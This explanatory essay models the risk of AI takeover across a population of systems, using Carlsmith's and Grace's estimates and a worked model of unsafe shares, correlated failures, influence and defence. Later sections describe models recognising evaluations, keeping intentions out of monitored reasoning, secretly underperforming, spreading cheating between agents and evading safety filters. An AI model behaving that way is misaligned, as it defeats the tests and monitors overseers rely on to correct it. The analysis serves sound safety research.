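A complete model of the danger from a population of AI systems would include the number of developers, how many systems run, how capable they are, what share are unsafe, how often they fail together, how they influence one another, and how well the rest can stop the unsafe ones. The best-known estimates of AI takeover risk leave out most of these factors.

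### Six steps without a headcount

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier steps had happened. He considered AI systems that can make plans, understand what power would let them do, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.

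| Step | Probability | Where numbers could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | Nowhere |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Nowhere |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | The unsafe share of new systems |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The number of developers and systems |
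| This adds up to humanity permanently losing power | 40% | The ratio of unsafe to safe capability |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nowhere |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

The fourth step requires only that "some" systems seek power, so three unsafe systems could satisfy it as well as three million. But Carlsmith argues that having more developers makes it more likely that at least one is careless, unless whatever makes AI safe or unsafe is the same for all of them. If, for illustration, the step's 65% probability came from ten developers with equal and independent chances of causing the damage, each would have a 10% chance. With 20 such developers, the step's probability would rise to 88% and the total from 5.1% to 6.9%. With five, the total would fall to 3.2%. Even an unlimited number of developers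 could raise the total only to 7.9%, because no step can exceed 100%.

Ratios could matter more in the fifth step. Carlsmith expects defenders to have AI too, and notes that unsafe systems might fight one another or cooperate. Carlsmith considers the human position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems seek power and also run most of the world's science and economic growth. This condition concerns shares of systems and activity, but the 40% estimate for the step covers both futures in which it holds and futures in which it doesn't. If safe systems nearly always contained unsafe ones, so that the step fell to 4%, the total would be 0.5%; if they never did, it would be 13%. Making both the fourth and fifth steps certain gives 20%, so assumptions about the number of systems can raise the total further only if they also change other steps.

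Changing all six probabilities can move the answer much further. Carlsmith got about 1% using low values throughout and about 40% using high ones. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* lists an estimate of 77% by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who used the same model. If all six probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 96% to produce Soares's 77%, compared with about 61% for Carlsmith's 5%.

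A later interactive version of the model replaces each probability with a range of expert opinion, but it still has no input for the number of systems. Ranges also make the result easy to misread. Suppose a model has two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%, but their median is 9%. Reporting the median would make uncertainty appear to lower the risk, although the chance of a catastrophe is still 25%.

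### Shares of the world's thinking

Grace (2023), in *Will AI end everything?*, does use shares, but of thinking rather than of systems. Grace expects AI to produce far more useful thinking than people do, and asks how much of it will serve bad goals:

1. AI agents do 28% of the thinking and can direct half of it to their own goals, which is 14% of the total.
2. Tools without goals do the other 72%. Agents gain control of a fifth of that, which is another 14%.
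3. Half of the agents' goals are bad, so about 14% of all AI thinking serves bad goals.

Grace describes these numbers as made up, and warns that an average share is a poor guide to the chance of disaster. In a fuller version of the model that covered a range of possible futures, more thinking went to bad goals than to good ones in 27% of them. This can happen even when bad goals get less than half of all thinking, because much human thinking doesn't go towards a good future either.

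Grace then lowered the 27% to 18% for two reasons. First, agents with different bad goals would hinder one another, whereas people who want a good future may want roughly the same one. Second, thinking isn't the only resource that matters. If AI systems can't own money, their human owners keep whatever the systems earn, so being clever doesn't automatically make a system rich.

### What one strong system is worth

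A population model can keep the number of systems and their capability separate. All the inputs below are invented.

1. Choose the unit. Here it is one running agent.
2. Set the number at each level of capability. There are 1,000 strong systems and 100,000 weak ones.
3. Set the unsafe share at each level. Of the strong systems, 10% are unsafe, which makes 100. Of the weak ones, 1% are, which makes 1,000.
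4. Decide how many weak systems one strong system is worth. Call this number w.

The capability-weighted share is then:

(w × unsafe strong systems + unsafe weak systems) ÷ (w × all strong systems + all weak systems)

| One strong system counts as | Unsafe share of the population |
|---|---|
| 1 weak system (a headcount) | 1.1% |
| 10 weak systems | 1.8% |
| 100 weak systems | 5.5% |
| 1,000 weak systems | 9.2% |

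At a weight of 100, for example, the unsafe systems count as 100 × 100 + 1,000 = 11,000 out of a weighted population of 200,000, or 5.5%.

The answer can't go above 10%, the unsafe share of the strong systems, however large the weight. The weight matters here only because the two groups differ in safety. If 5% of each group were unsafe, the answer would be 5% for any weight. If the strong systems were the safer group, with 1% unsafe against 10% of the weak systems, a larger weight would lower the answer, from 9.9% by headcount to 1.8% at a weight of 1,000.

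It isn't obvious which group is less safe in practice. Carlsmith suggests that developers who spend less on safety may advance faster, so the least careful developers would have the most powerful systems. But according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called that model both its best-aligned so far and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because rare misbehaviour by a more capable model can do more harm. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but each incident is 100 times as harmful, the expected harm is ten times as high.

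There is no agreed way to set the weight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes AI systems by capability, autonomy, outside access, persistence and strategic skill, and points out that scoring each from 0 to 1 wouldn't show how much each should count. When it is easy to tell which attempt at a task succeeded, Elo ratings offer a rough guide, since a weight of 100 corresponds to an 800-point lead. For a task that weak systems can't do at all, the weight is effectively infinite and only the 10% matters.

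### Adding correlation, influence and defence

At a weight of 100, the unsafe share is 5.5%. Three further steps decide whether that is dangerous.

If failures are correlated, the actual unsafe share can be far from the 5.5% average. If the 1,000 strong systems fail independently, about 100 of them will be unsafe, and the unsafe share of the whole population will be close to 5.5%. But if they are all copies of one model with a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, either all of them are unsafe or none are. The population's unsafe share is then 0.5% nine times out of ten and 50.5% the tenth time, which still averages 5.5%.

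Influence can be added as a multiplier. Suppose each unsafe system turns b others like itself, each of which turns b more. While the unsafe share is small, the total grows by a factor of

1 + b + b² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − b)

If b is 0.2, meaning that every five unsafe systems make one more unsafe, the unsafe share rises from 5.5% to 6.9%. If b is 0.5, it doubles to 11%. If b reaches 1, the spread stops only when few safe systems remain.

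The largest unsafe share that safe systems can contain depends on their defence. If they devote a tenth of their capability to defence, and stopping an attack takes as much capability as making one, they can contain an unsafe share of up to 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9.1%. With the starting inputs, the unsafe share is below this limit, so the safe majority can contain it.

### Changing one assumption at a time

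| Change | Unsafe share | Most that defence can contain | Contained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 9.1% | Yes |
| Ten times as many systems of both kinds | 5.5% | 9.1% | Yes |
| Ten times as many weak systems | 1.8% | 9.1% | Yes |
| 2% of weak systems are unsafe, not 1% | 6.0% | 9.1% | Yes |
| 20% of strong systems are unsafe, not 10% | 10.5% | 9.1% | No |
| A strong system counts as 10 weak ones | 1.8% | 9.1% | Yes |
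| A strong system counts as 1,000 weak ones | 9.2% | 9.1% | No, narrowly |
| All strong systems fail together | 50.5% or 0.5% | 9.1% | Nine times in ten |
| Five unsafe systems turn one more | 6.9% | 9.1% | Yes |
| Two unsafe systems turn one more | 11% | 9.1% | No |
| Defence costs twice as much as attack | 5.5% | 4.8% | No |

Doubling the unsafe share of the strong systems adds only 100 unsafe systems but reverses the conclusion, while doubling it among the weak ones adds 1,000 and barely changes the result. A researcher with time to study only one group should therefore choose the strong one, provided that a strong system matters about as much as 100 weak ones.

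The row with ten times as many weak systems needs some caution. The unsafe share falls to 1.8%, even though there are 9,000 more unsafe systems, because the model treats the new safe chatbots as defenders. If weak systems can neither attack strong ones nor defend against them, the calculation should exclude them, in which case the unsafe share is 10% and the defence fails.

Changing one assumption at a time can also miss failures that occur only when several change together. If 15% of strong systems are unsafe, the unsafe share of all systems is 8%, which the defence can contain. If instead every five unsafe systems make one more system unsafe, the share is 6.9%, which the defence can also contain. If both are true, the share is 10% and the defence fails.

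The starting result, that the majority holds, comes almost entirely from setting the limit at 9.1%. Published models have the same weakness, though few papers state it as openly as *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). Its economic model studies AI agents that value a flawed measure of success as well as profits, and so may divert effort to that measure. Some of its inputs are answers from versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. The paper notes that the low level of diversion it finds without a shared risk is "largely an input". The model itself adds an estimate of feedback, using a multiplier of the same form as the one above. The multiplier was between 1.004 and 1.019, so feedback added less than 2%. But two sets of answers still implied a 68% and an 83% chance of a loss that hits everyone.

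### A different rule for harm reverses the table

Every row in the table is based on the assumption that harm depends on the ratio of unsafe to safe capability. The ratio is irrelevant if a single success by an unsafe system causes a catastrophe that nobody can stop. If each of the 1,100 unsafe systems has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, at least one will almost certainly succeed, however many safe systems there are.

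The rule also determines whether correlated failures are safer than independent ones. If only strong systems can do serious harm and they all fail together, the chance of disaster is 10%. That is higher than with independent failures if the majority can contain 100 unsafe systems, but much lower if one unsafe system is enough to cause disaster.

If harm begins at a fixed number of agents, the size of the population matters again. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of cooperating agents tends to grow once it has more than 463 members. The model's 100 unsafe strong systems are below that number. Having ten times as many systems of both kinds would keep every ratio in the model the same but raise the number of unsafe strong systems to 1,000, well above 463.

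To find out which rule applies, researchers would have to examine how a particular harm happens, for example whether an attacker needs to overpower defenders or only to get past them once. They couldn't learn this from more data on the counts.

### Safety isn't a fixed property

A system's safety can depend on its situation, but the model sets the unsafe share in its third step and adds influence later, as though each system were safe or unsafe before it met any others. Carlsmith calls a system "practically" aligned if it doesn't seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets, and fully aligned if it wouldn't do so in any situation. Most of Carlsmith's argument concerns practical alignment, which depends on a system's abilities, aims and circumstances, so moving a practically aligned system to a new job can make it unsafe without changing its weights.

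Those circumstances include the other systems. Vaid found that models that seldom cheated alone nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, even though their weights hadn't changed, and argues that testing agents in isolation misses this. Carlsmith describes a slower version, in which an unsafe system behaves well for years because it would get caught if it didn't, then misbehaves once other systems have caused enough disruption to improve its chances. The share of unsafe systems is therefore partly an output of the population model as well as an input.

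In the July attack on Hugging Face, the share of agents that attacked was about 2% or over 90%, depending on which agents are counted. Using 2% as the unsafe share of the strong systems gives an overall unsafe share of 1.5%, far below the 9.1% limit. Using 90% gives 45.5%, five times the limit. No other realistic change to a single input changes the answer as much.

A modeller could measure separately how agents behave alone and how they influence one another. But the modeller would have to measure influence in groups with the same tasks, tools and rewards as the real population, because the same agents can spread cheating on one problem but not on another.

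### What tests in 2026 measured

No accepted test measures the unsafe share. Developers mostly publish how often a model misbehaves per reply or per task. For example, Anthropic reported that monitoring inside the company caught Claude Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own.

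Converting that rate into a share of unsafe systems requires knowing how the incidents are distributed across instances. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.01% and 10,000 instances each produce 1,000 completions, for a total of 1,000 incidents. If the incidents are spread at random, about 950 instances misbehave at least once, or 9.5%. If they all come from one instance that misbehaves every time, the share is 0.01%. Recording which instance caused each incident could distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't show how the other instances would act with a different task or among different neighbours.

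The same problem affects the forecasts that Williams and colleagues made by having new OpenAI models continue real conversations. Their method scores one reply at a time. It was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about one in 33,000 ChatGPT conversations. It is better at showing whether a known problem is growing. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. Modellers could use such forecasts to judge whether to raise or lower an input, even without knowing its true value.

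Williams and colleagues also adapted the method to coding agents. One model did the work while another imitated the files and services the first would have used. A third model was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. These simulations are closer to an agent's work than chats are, but they reconstruct one agent's work at a time, so they can't show what would happen if hundreds of agents found a way to exchange messages.

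Some safety reports give only a comparison or a verbal rating. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than an earlier Claude model. Elsewhere, Anthropic rated a model's overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Such judgements can help a company decide whether to release a model, but they can't be used to fill in the third step of the population model.

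### When unsafe systems recognise the test

Suppose a developer did test a sample of systems and the test flagged 2% of them as unsafe. To estimate the true share, the developer has to correct for the test's mistakes:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a developer's test flags 2% of systems as unsafe, the true share depends on the test's error rates. If the test wrongly flags 1% of safe systems and catches 90% of unsafe ones, about 1.1% of systems are unsafe. But if most unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 20% of them, the same result means that 5.3% are unsafe. To measure the catch rate, the developer would need to test systems already known to be unsafe in the relevant way. Researchers can train models to misbehave for this purpose, but such models may be easier to catch than ones that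 became unsafe by accident.

This problem has already affected a leading model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo found that the model often recognised evaluations, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch the model if the model secretly underperformed on purpose. Williams and colleagues found that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of runs in alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

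Monitoring real work avoids part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company monitored complete records of the model's work inside OpenAI, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Complete records can reveal every visible incident, including those too rare to appear in a sample. They are less useful if the model can keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, and Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor.

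Independent researchers have even less data. OpenAI acknowledges that the companies that built the models often hold the most informative evidence, because users' conversations are private. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with public conversations from WildChat, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. Outsiders can therefore make rough estimates for chatbots, but they have no similar public record of agents working in groups.

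Even over a long series of measurements, a falling rate of incidents could mean either that fewer systems are unsafe or that the unsafe ones have become harder to catch. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to misbehave less often where people can see it, whether or not they are safer, because they get better at predicting what people will notice.
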